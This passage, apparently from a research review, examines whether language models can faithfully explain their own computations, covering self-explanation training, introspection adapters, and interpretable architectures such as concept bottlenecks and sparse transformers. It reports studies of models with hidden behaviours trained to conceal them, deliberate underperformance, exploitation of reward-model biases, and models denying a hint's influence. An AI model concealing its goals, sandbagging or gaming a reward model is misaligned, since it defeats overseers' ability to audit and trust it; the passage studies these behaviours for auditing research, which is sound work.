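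Atkinson and colleagues looked for a shared store by comparing which parts of an adapter matter for choosing and which matter for reporting. They trained a small new adapter for a single character on top of the faithful checkpoint, and another for the same character on top of the unfaithful one. They then kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the first reported faithfully. For each adapter, they increased its strength from zero to full in seven steps and estimated how much each part contributed to the change in the model's output. This gives one list of scores for the choice, *a*, and one for the report, *b*. The attribution similarity is the cosine between them:

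$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

For example, suppose an adapter has three parts that score 4, 1 and 0 for the choice. If they score 3, 2 and 0 for the report, the similarity is 0.94, and if they score 0, 1 and 4, it is 0.06.

The average similarity score was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36. The adapter's contribution peaked at layer 38 for both reporting and choosing in the faithful models, but in the unfaithful models it peaked at layer 38 for reporting and layer 49 for choosing. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. Because this test changes the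 network directly, it is stronger evidence of a shared cause than the similarity scores.

The measure doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so in principle it could help with claims that nobody can check. But it can't yet establish that an individual model is faithful, because scores varied widely among the faithful models, with a standard deviation of 0.26, and the two groups' scores overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues regard a low score as weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because a model could report correctly through a separate mechanism.

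The comparison is also confounded, because every faithful model came from one checkpoint and every unfaithful model from the other. The similarity might reflect some other difference between the checkpoints. Within the unfaithful checkpoint, the model reported some of its 100 characters better than others, but the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.197, barely distinguishable from zero.

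Even a shared store doesn't show that the model observes itself deciding. It might retrieve "Prometheus likes noise" when it chooses and retrieve it again when somebody asks about the choice. The report would correctly describe the decision rule and be grounded in the preference behind it, but it wouldn't describe how the model made any particular decision. If the model once picked hotel B only because it came second in the list, a report based on the stored preference would still cite the noise.

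### Other learned behaviours

Plunkett and colleagues adapted their method from a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on simpler behaviours. Some models learned to take risky gambles, some to write insecure code, and some to steer a conversation so the user would say a secret word. The models could then describe these tendencies, although no training example had done so. Betley and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the behaviour caused the report or the training caused both.

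Later work makes it plausible that one simple change causes both the behaviour and the model's report of it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced all three results with a rank-1 adapter on a single layer. The models described their behaviour correctly in 100% of answers for gambles, 85% for code, and 66% and 56% for two secret words. Adding one fixed vector to the activations worked about as well. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that fine-tuning often amounts to adding a constant vector that pushes the model towards a general concept. A push towards "risk" could make a model take a gamble and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without any separate knowledge of its own behaviour.

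One constant push can hardly explain the reports about Prometheus and the other characters, because the same model has to give different weights for each. But those preferences are still simple, since they are five numbers that combine by addition, and Atkinson and colleagues installed them with small adapters. Most of the reasons people ask a model about don't have this form.

Training can also make a behaviour harder to report. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. The share of dishes for which it listed none of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when asked what a traditional chef would use that it would avoid, the model named an average of 0.48 of the banned ingredients before training, 0.16 after training on example recipes, and 0.07 after training with a reward.

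The model also became less likely to mention the ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use, so it seems to have learned to avoid the words in any context. A model that avoids writing "garlic" will have trouble reporting that it avoids garlic, so the cause here may have little to do with depth. Yet when Agarwal asked only which ingredients the model itself would use, its answers correctly predicted whether it would leave out a given banned ingredient 87.8% of the time. Predictions based only on how often it avoided each ingredient overall would have been correct 77.4% of the time.

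## Training a model to describe its own computation

Agarwal's model was not trained to report which ingredients it avoided, but Plunkett and colleagues did train for accurate reports in their second round, and the reports improved. If self-explanations are unfaithful because ordinary training never rewards faithful ones, a developer who can find out what a network computes should be able to train it to describe that computation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using open models, mostly with about 8 billion parameters.

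### An answer key from interpretability tools

The method involves a target, which is the model under study, and an explainer, which writes the explanations. For self-explanation, the explainer starts out as a copy of the target. An interpretability procedure *T* works out the true answer to each question *q* about the target *M*. Training then adjusts the explainer to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p_E\big(T(M,q)\mid q\big)\right]$$

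where $p_E$ is the probability that the explainer gives to the text of the true answer. This is the ordinary next-token objective. It scores each text by itself, without the comparison between reports and behaviour that Pres and colleagues found missing from standard training. The comparison happens earlier, when the researchers build the dataset, because they take its descriptions from measurements of the network. If the method works, the next-token objective doesn't prevent a model from learning to explain itself, and the problem with ordinary pretraining lies in the texts it uses.

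In the feature task, the explainer has to describe what a feature represents. If a direction in the target's residual stream is active on the words "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right answer is "city names". The researchers insert the feature's vector into the question where a word would normally go. The correct answers come from Neuronpedia, a public database in which language models label features based on the texts that activate them.

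In the patching task, the target completes "Paris is the capital of". The researchers then replace its activation at "Paris" with the one from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the output changes from "France" to "Italy". The explainer receives the sentence, the inserted vector and its location, and has to state whether the replacement changes the output and, if so, to what.

The hint task uses multiple-choice questions that end with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B". The explainer has to state whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and what it would be. If the target picks B with the hint and C without it, the correct reply is that the answer would change to C. The table shows how often the explanation was right in both respects when the target was Qwen3-8B:

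| Task | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing an activation | 5.0% | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Effect of removing the hint | 8.9% | 83.4% | 58.1% |

Before this training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change on only 8.6% of the hint questions, although it changed on about two-thirds of them. Qwen denied the hints' influence, much as the chains of thought in the original hint experiments left it out. Training on 12,642 questions largely corrected this, as expected if the training claim is true.

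The comparison with Llama repeats the earlier test of a model against an observer, and here the model did better than the observer. When Llama was the target, it also did better than Qwen, but by a smaller margin (63.8% to 56.7% on hints and 48.6% to 41.7% on patching). *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage with the same two models, so the advantage may depend on the details of the task.

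The tasks also differ in what the model has to explain. The hint task concerns the decision rule. A model could pass it by working out what it would answer without the hint, which is a form of the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed. The patching task comes closer to the mechanism. But in the patching and feature tasks, the vector enters at the bottom of the explainer, so all the explainer's layers can process it, whereas in an ordinary conversation only the layers above a cached state can process that state.

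Training a model to describe itself also took fewer examples than training another model to describe it. On the feature task, Llama 3.1 8B trained on 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the full training set, reached 71% of the score it achieved with the full set. Qwen, trained to describe the same Llama features, reached 35% of its own full-set score, which was lower than Llama's. Li and colleagues also tried a method that finds the most similar feature in the training set and copies its description. They estimate that this method needs about a hundred times as many examples as Llama to do equally well.

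### Sharing a representational space

*Can LLMs Introspect?* objects that a model's advantage over other models in such experiments comes from the architecture. The model's layers already work in their own representational space, so they can use a vector from that space directly, while another model must first learn to translate it. On this view, a model can describe its own features well without any special way of processing information about itself.

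The feature results largely bear this out. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how similar each model's activations were to Llama's. They scored descriptions of new features by their agreement with the answer key. They also asked for descriptions of whole activations, which combine many features, and scored these by how well they predicted where similar activations would occur in other texts. Both scores run up to 100:

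| Explainer | Similarity of activations | Score on new features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | Identical before training | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after alignment | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The predecessor described Llama 3.1's features as well as Llama 3.1 itself did. The 70-billion-parameter model uses longer vectors, so the researchers added a matrix to convert between the two lengths. Training this matrix in advance to align the two models' activations raised the larger model's score from 63.9 to 74.1 on new features and from 12.6 to 33.8 on whole activations. Having similar activations to the model being described evidently matters more for this task than being that model.

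The hint task avoids the objection in this form, because both explainers received only text, and Qwen's lead over Llama was largest there, at 25 percentage points. In the patching task, Qwen still reached 59.9% when the researchers trained it without the inserted vector, more than Llama achieved with it. So a shared space can't account for the whole lead. But the patching task has a weakness, since Qwen could get most of its score by predicting the outcome from the sentence, without reading the activation. In their survey of interpretability, Barez and colleagues cite a similar finding that models can pass standard tests of describing activations without access to the target's internals.

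Where the objection holds, it is a reason not to call the explanations introspection in the strong sense, which requires a second-order representation, but it doesn't make them false. If a network can read its own activations more easily because it already computes in the same activation space, its architecture helps it explain itself.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* also warns that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each task, so their results don't rule this out. A Qwen model that has learned to predict the effect of hints might still say it carried the 1 when explaining how it added two numbers, even if it computed the sum another way.

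### Mistakes in the answer key

An explainer trained on the output of interpretability tools also learns from their errors. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions with the lowest possible score and attributed only about 27% of them to the explainer's own unexplained mistakes. Poor reference labels accounted for 43.5%, and most of the rest came from features that almost never activate. In one case, a feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", and the explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the reference label mentioned technical terms about computation.

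A model can describe its features better than the labels it learns from. In a test of how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity, Llama's own descriptions scored 45.1 and the official labels 43.3. This is possible when the labels' mistakes are scattered, because a model that learns the general relation between vectors and meanings won't reproduce each one. If the labeling tool makes the same kind of mistake throughout, the model will probably learn it, and a test that uses the same tool will count the mistake as correct.

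The answer keys for patching and hints are more reliable because they record what the target model did when the researchers changed something, so nobody had to interpret the result. But each answer covers only one change, such as replacing the activation at "Paris". To train Claude to explain how it adds, Anthropic would need many verified accounts of how several routes combine, but attribution graphs give satisfying insight for only a minority of prompts. Li and colleagues recommend checking trained explanations against more rigorous methods wherever much depends on them.

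### When behaviour changes and the answer key does not

Strictly speaking, none of these explainers explains itself, because training changes the explainer while the target stays frozen. The explainer may then also answer ordinary questions differently. Suppose Qwen originally picked A with a hint and B without it, but picks B either way after explanation training. If the trained model then generates the explanation that removing the hint would change the answer from A to B, the explanation would match the answer key because it is true of the original model, but it would be false of the trained one. Li and colleagues accept this and argue that explaining an existing model is more useful than insisting on strict self-explanation.

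Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, examined what happens when the two come apart. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and added a second term to the objective to limit how far its behaviour could drift:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(e \mid q)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

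Here *e* is the fixed explanation for question *q*, and $p_0$ and *p* are the probabilities that the original and the current model give to an answer *y*. The KL divergence measures how far apart these probabilities are, and λ sets the weight of this second term, which reduced the drift but did not eliminate it.

On new hint questions, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time. The gap comes entirely from questions where the two behaviours call for different explanations. Guo and colleagues report that when the model's explanation matched one of the two behaviours on these hint questions, it matched the current one 79% of the time. The equivalent figure was 82% when the model had to say whether a system prompt would change its verdict on the writer of a Reddit post, and 63% when it had to say whether the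 user's stated role affected a refusal.

This result is stronger evidence of grounding than a high score against a fixed answer key. An explainer can get a high score by drawing on its own computation, or by learning what the key tends to contain, as an outside observer could. Both methods give the same answers while the model's behaviour agrees with the key, but they should give different answers once the behaviour changes and the key does not. An explainer that had only learned the key would keep reproducing it, and the training objective would reward it for doing so, whereas an explanation that depends on the current behaviour should change with it. The result therefore also counts against the kind of stored self-knowledge that Plunkett and colleagues could not rule out. Binder and colleagues used the same reasoning when they changed GPT-4o's behaviour after teaching it to predict itself.

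The changed model's current behaviour might have become easier to predict. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B to explain the changed model, while also training it to behave more like that model. The copy's explanations matched the changed model's behaviour 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the changed model's own explanations. The copy is much more similar to the changed model than Llama is to Qwen, so the result also largely answers the objection that models predict themselves better only because the observer is too different. The copy also explained its own behaviour better than the behaviour it had been trained to explain.

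The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside the network. They took two questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to only one of them. At each layer and position, they copied an activation from one question to the other and measured its effect on the answer. They made the same replacement in the prompts that asked for an explanation. The effect of a replacement is

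$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the score for an output. If the score is 2 in the target run, 8 in the source run and 5 after the replacement, the effect is 0.5. Replacements that strongly affected the answer also strongly affected the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the limit on drift, and 0.20 in the original model. The explanation thus depends largely on the same states as the behaviour, unlike the line-width reports, which relied on a separate copy of the count.

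The evidence is less consistent for the answer the model would give without the hint. Copying activations in one direction had related effects on behaviour and explanation, but copying them in the other direction did not, and the researchers can't explain the difference. The model can also answer the questions by simulating itself, and a simulated answer will reflect any drift in the weights. Such a report is based on the current decision rule, but it doesn't require the model to observe a computation it has already carried out.

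### Explaining behaviour that nobody explained to the model

Drift happens by accident during training, so Guo and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour on purpose. They invented multiple-choice questions about things that don't exist, such as the label assigned to a "sorvian crystal specimen" under the "Lomar schema". They trained the model to give particular answers to these questions while training it to explain its behaviour on ordinary hint questions, but never showed it explanations for the invented questions.

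The model nevertheless explained its answers to the invented questions correctly 90.5% of the time, and reached 79.8% on new invented questions. It could have explained the first set by recalling the answers it had learned, but it had learned none for the new set. When given a hint, it usually followed it, so the difficult part was stating which of the four meaningless options it would have chosen without the hint. Its choices were spread almost evenly over the four positions, so always naming the same letter would not have worked. A model given only the explanation training did no better than chance at explaining this model's answers.

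Explanations also followed changes in behaviour caused by more realistic training, including training on conversations rewritten to sound warmer and on examples of blunt refusals. A developer might therefore not need new explanations to train on each time a model changes. Those explanations could even describe a different model. When the researchers trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases, Qwen's explanations still matched its own current behaviour better than they matched Llama's behaviour or Qwen's original behaviour, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

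It isn't clear when this coupling occurs. Without the limit on drift, explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. In an experiment that deliberately corrupted some of the labels, coupling appeared when at least 70% of all the labels agreed with the model's current behaviour, and accuracy collapsed at 60% or below. Guo and colleagues infer that the labels must stay close to what the model currently does. Yet when they raised the learning rate, behaviour drifted further and explanations favoured the current behaviour over the old by a wider margin, which they count as evidence against their own account. Low-rank adapters produced the effect only at rank 96 or more.

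The result held for four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, but each model learned to explain only one kind of cue. The method needs cues that sometimes change the answer and sometimes don't. If a model refuses almost every harmful request whatever the user's role, it can score well by always writing that its refusal would not change. The training may also make models worse at other tasks. When the researchers combined refusal explanations with training on general web text, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 87.3% to 82.6%, although the web text may have caused the fall.

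### One adapter for many models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, varied the model instead of waiting for one model to change. They fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as adding errors when a user asks it to fix spelling. Then they trained a single low-rank adapter that, when added to any of these versions, makes it describe its behaviour. For version *i*, the combined weights are

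$$W_i' = W + \Delta_i + A$$

where *W* is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the change that installed the behaviour, and *A* is the shared adapter. Training adjusts only *A*. A second stage of training taught the adapter to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

Since *A* is the same for every version, it can't contain the answer for a particular one. If two versions with the same adapter describe themselves differently in reply to the same question, the difference must come from $\Delta_i$ or random sampling. The descriptions also have to be accurate for models outside the adapter's training set, so memorising that set is not enough.

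Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, and are trained not to admit them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that reads a model's internals. When the researchers asked the models directly, with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their hidden behaviour correctly at least once.

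The adapter seems to draw out information the models already have. On the smaller Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, and adding one fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Single-layer adapters worked best around the middle of the network and worse after it. This fits Atkinson and colleagues' finding that a preference has to be available early enough to affect the model's words. In the Qwen3 family, correct descriptions of new behaviours similar to those in training rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate was below 10% at every size.

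However, the adapter's correct descriptions are hard to tell from its false ones, because it tends to describe the behaviours it was trained to report even when a model lacks them. For instance, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that do underperform on purpose, and in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense, because they did not test whether an outside model with the same training data could do as well.

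The adapter also gets a model to report its habits more readily than the reasons for them. One test model had learned dozens of habits that exploit the biases of a reward model, a system that scores replies during training. It reported 16 of 52 such habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported their shared aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

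## Whether a different architecture would do better

Training made Qwen3-8B's explanations much more accurate, but nothing in the network guarantees that any particular explanation is true. If Qwen had written that the hint made no difference, its answer to the question would have stayed the same. To guarantee faithfulness, a design would have to compute the output only through the explanation, so that changing the explanation would also change what the output depends on.

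### Explanations that take part in the computation

A hospital risk score that adds points for age and blood pressure already works this way, because the points are both the explanation and the calculation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, extended the idea to neural networks. In its simplest form, their model's score for an answer is

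$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

where $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly concept *i* is present in the input *x*, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the weight of that concept for this input. Neural networks can compute both. The explanation is the list of concepts with their values and weights. Suppose a model that reads handwritten digits gives "diagonal stroke" a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and "closed loop" a value of 0.5 and a weight of −1. Its score for "7" is then 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3.

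Since the weights depend on the input, the network could ignore the concepts and work out the answer in the weights. To discourage this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a penalty during training:

$$\left\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x) \right\rVert$$

Here $J_h$ measures how the concept values change when the input changes slightly. The penalty is zero if the score responds to a small change in the input as it would if the weights were constant.

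In their experiments the network learned its own concepts, and people had to work out what each one meant by looking at the images that activated it most. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use concepts that people choose and name in advance. People label training examples with concepts such as "black wings", and the model learns to predict the concepts from the input and then predict the answer from the concepts alone.

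### A language model with named concepts

A language model needs a much longer list of concepts than a model that identifies birds. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, compiled one for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. They had a language model tag 6.6 million documents, then grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. These include topics, such as Mediterranean cuisine, and matters of style. A second model then labelled about 11 billion short passages of training text with these concepts.

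Steerling scores a possible next piece of text as follows:

1. A stack of transformer layers produces a hidden state *h* at the position the model has to fill.
2. A small network gives each named concept a value between 0 and 1. Another does the same for unnamed concepts, which the model learns for itself and which are three times as numerous.
3. Each concept has its own vector. The model multiplies the vectors by their values and adds them up, giving a named part $\hat k$ and an unnamed part $\hat u$.
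4. A residual, $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$, holds whatever the concepts miss.
5. The output matrix has a row $w_y$ for each token *y*. The model multiplies this row by each of the three parts and adds the results to get the token's score:

$$\mathrm{score}(y) = w_y\cdot\hat k \;+\; w_y\cdot\hat u \;+\; w_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

Suppose the text so far is "The striker scored a" and the score for "goal" is 5. The concept "football" might contribute 2.5, "sports reporting" 0.5, the unnamed concepts 1.5 and the residual 0.5. Setting "football" to zero and holding the rest fixed lowers the score to exactly 2.5. Claude's explanation of its sum was not connected to its answer in this way.

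The residual makes the three parts add up to *h* for any set of concepts, even useless ones, so the exact sum matters less than how much of the score comes from the concepts. Madsen and colleagues encourage the model to rely on concepts by randomly dropping some of the residual during training. After instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, concepts accounted for 89.3% of the total size of the contributions. That figure includes unnamed concepts. In the football example it would be 90%, although the named concepts contribute only 60%.

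So the output can still bypass the explanation. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual but kept it because the model was much less capable without it. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off in other designs. A strict bottleneck may discard information that the list of concepts doesn't cover, and some designers add a second pathway to carry it.

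The module also comes after the last transformer layer, so it explains only the final step. If Steerling added 36 and 59, the module might show that a concept such as "arithmetic" raised the score of the right answer. Any routes that estimated the size of the sum or found its last digit would be in the earlier layers, which are as hard to interpret as Claude's. Madsen and colleagues claim a guarantee only for specified questions about attribution.

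### What the concepts cost

Steerling's benchmark scores are below those of most recent open models of similar size. The two averages in this table cover different sets of tests:

| Model | Average before instruction training | Average after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
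| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the concepts. Madsen and colleagues have better evidence from smaller models, which they trained with and without the module across a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the module lowers performance by a small amount that stays constant with scale. Its share of the parameters shrinks as models grow, and is about 4% in Steerling. However, these results are for the version with a residual, so they don't show how much performance would drop with a bottleneck that the output can't bypass.

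### When a concept carries more than its name

Even without a bypass, a concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't convey, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", using a set of images that contained neither digit. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept values. The correct value of both concepts was always zero, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

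The explanation is that the first network outputs a probability, and this varies with how much an image looks like a 4. Suppose it gives these values:

| Digit in the image | True value of "is 4" | Value the network gives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.20 | Odd |
| 7 | 0 | 0.12 | Odd |
| 2 | 0 | 0.03 | Even |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | Even |

The second network can answer "odd" whenever the value is above 0.08 and be right every time. Its explanation for the 9 would be that "is 4" had a value of 0.20. This is numerically faithful, because lowering the value to 0.01 would change the answer to "even". But a reader would take it to mean that the network classified the digit as possibly a 4, and that this somehow made it odd. The value is actually a rough measure of shape that happens to separate these digits.

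Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would close this particular leak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this, and reports that designs with a richer representation of each concept tend to leak more. But twenty yes-or-no values can still form more than a million combinations, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal more about the data than one might expect.

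Adding an unnamed concept didn't solve the problem either. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but only two were named in the model. They added an unnamed concept to capture the third, but it didn't do so consistently and sometimes captured information about the two named ones.

Madsen and colleagues accept that leakage can make Steerling's concept names inaccurate while leaving its numbers correct. Their example is a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Early in training, they often replaced the model's concept values with the correct labels, which left less room for extra information in those values. They phased this out so that the finished model would work with its own values. They also penalised linear dependence between the named and unnamed parts, but the measured dependence rose from 1.55 to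 2.86 during instruction training.

They also checked the names by having a language model rate how well each concept's label fits the words it most strongly promotes. The average rating was 3.81 out of 5. This check can expose a badly wrong name, but if the "sports" concept also contains a small amount of gender information, that might not show up among its top words.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. If a list of concepts omits "scales", a model that uses only the list may be unable to recognise reptiles. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds correctly when an expert corrects its concepts. This standard is reasonable for a tool that works alongside an expert, but it is too weak for an explanation, because a reader who sees only the concept names will misjudge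 what the answer depended on. A model without leakage might recognise fewer reptiles, but the concept names would account for its answers.

A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in one design, but that design predicts the answer from the image, so its concepts don't need to carry any information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test. It retrains a model with the concept labels shuffled among the images, so any remaining ability to predict the answer must come from something other than the labels. The test found no sign of leakage in the paper's own design but strong leakage in an older one.

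Another approach uses sentences as the bottleneck. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a fixed model describes an image in captions, and a separate classifier labels the image from those captions. Because the captioning model isn't trained with the classifier, the two can't learn a private code. One could build a language model this way, with one network writing reasons and another answering from those reasons alone. The answer would then have to depend on the written reasons, whereas a model that writes a chain of thought can still go back to the question and bypass what it wrote. But a hint could still influence which reasons the first network wrote without being mentioned in them.

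### Transformers with few connections

A less drastic change keeps the transformer and removes most of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until as few as one in a thousand remained. The models still predict the next token, but each neuron has only a few connections, which makes it easier to trace what it does.

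For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the network that could do the task with every other component fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit and keeping everything else severely damaged performance, so the model did depend on it.

One task was to close quoted text with a matching quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The full circuit has 12 components and 9 connections.

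Another circuit determines whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a very long list should dilute this average and cause a mistake, and the complete model did make that mistake. Long lists also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability. An account of a mechanism is much better supported when it predicts an unfamiliar failure than when it merely sounds right.

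*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Interpreting each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day, and the circuits for harder tasks were less clean. The team has also begun to train sparse models to imitate ordinary ones layer by layer. In early tests, changing "double quote" to "single quote" in the sparse copy made the original model more likely to write a single quote.

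### Loops and hidden reasoning

Zhang and colleagues name incomplete self-access, one-way processing and limited depth as possible obstacles to introspection. Two kinds of design address the last two. A recurrent-depth model runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. A latent-reasoning model feeds an internal vector back in as its next input instead of a written token.

Either design could help with results that form in late layers. If a 40-layer model passes its final state through the layers again, all 40 layers, instead of only the top ten, can work on a result from layer 30. A vector can also hold far more than the 17 or so bits of a written token. With 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, its limit is 64,000 bits, though noise and training would leave much less in use.

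Looping removes the fixed-depth limit only if the number of loops can grow with the problem. In that case, the model no longer has to write down its intermediate steps. In the card problem, a looping model could keep every arrangement in its vectors and print only the last one. It would have better access to its own late results, but readers would lose the written steps that METR found informative. Its truthfulness about those results would still depend on its training, and looping would not give it access to its own weights.

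### Text that does not run left to right

Steerling is a diffusion language model. In training, it learns to restore words in a text that are hidden by a special mask token. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills in the position where its prediction has the highest confidence, then runs again and fills in another. It can therefore write the end of a sentence before the beginning.

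Diffusion language models are trained on text with masked words, which helps people who want to know which parts of a prompt mattered. They can replace a word with the mask and measure how the output's score changes. An ordinary model may behave strangely when given an artificial blank, because its training included none.

Diffusion does less for self-explanation, and may make one part of it harder. A standard diffusion model has no key-value cache to read when it later explains an answer. Each new word changes the context for all the others, so the model recomputes its states at every step and only the words carry over. Steerling stores the states of a block, but only once the block is complete. When explaining an answer in a later block, it could read how the network represents the finished answer, which may differ from the state in which it chose that answer.

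The concept module doesn't depend on diffusion. Madsen and colleagues also added it to ordinary models that predict the next token, and all four of their interpretability measures improved with scale there too. This is further evidence against the output claim, since a model can write one token at a time and still have an exact breakdown of each token's score.

### Readable models and self-explaining models

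The breakdown comes from software that reads Steerling's activations and adds up the contributions. If a user asks Steerling why it wrote "goal", it generates a reply like any other language model, and nothing forces that reply to match the breakdown for "goal". The reply would have its own breakdown, which would show why the model chose those words but not whether they were true.

Sparse transformers have the same limitation. Researchers can trace how one closes a quotation, but it was trained only on Python code and can't explain the process. Both designs make a model easier for others to interpret without enabling it to describe what it did.

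A developer could narrow the gap by having software add the largest contributions to the conversation for the model to describe. The model's account would then be based on a measurement, and a user could compare the account with that measurement. As future work, Madsen and colleagues list explanations in ordinary language that stay tied to the breakdown of contributions.

### Redesign or further training

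The best argument for a new architecture is that people shouldn't have to trust the model's account of itself. A trained explainer may do well on the questions researchers thought of and fail on others without warning. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter sometimes reported deliberate underperformance in models that were not underperforming deliberately. If the architecture has a built-in breakdown into concepts, an auditor can calculate how much a concept contributed to any word and test the result by changing the concept. Madsen and colleagues add that two equally accurate models can work differently inside and yield contradictory explanations, so it helps to fix the concepts before training begins. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues more broadly for treating concepts as a basic design choice, like the attention mechanism. Training also cannot let layer 20 of an ordinary transformer directly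 read layer 30's output.

Supporters of training can reply that ordinary transformers have already produced reports that depend on their internal states. In experiments by Atkinson and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, training made a model's reports more faithful without a new architecture. Results from late layers can also reach the lowest layers again through text the model writes. Developers can use both approaches with their most capable models, whereas sparse networks may never become as capable.

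The new designs also depend on training. Steerling's architecture ensures that the contributions add up, but only training keeps the residual small and makes a concept called "sports" stand for sports. A redesign therefore gives a firmer guarantee about the numbers, but someone still has to test what those numbers represent.

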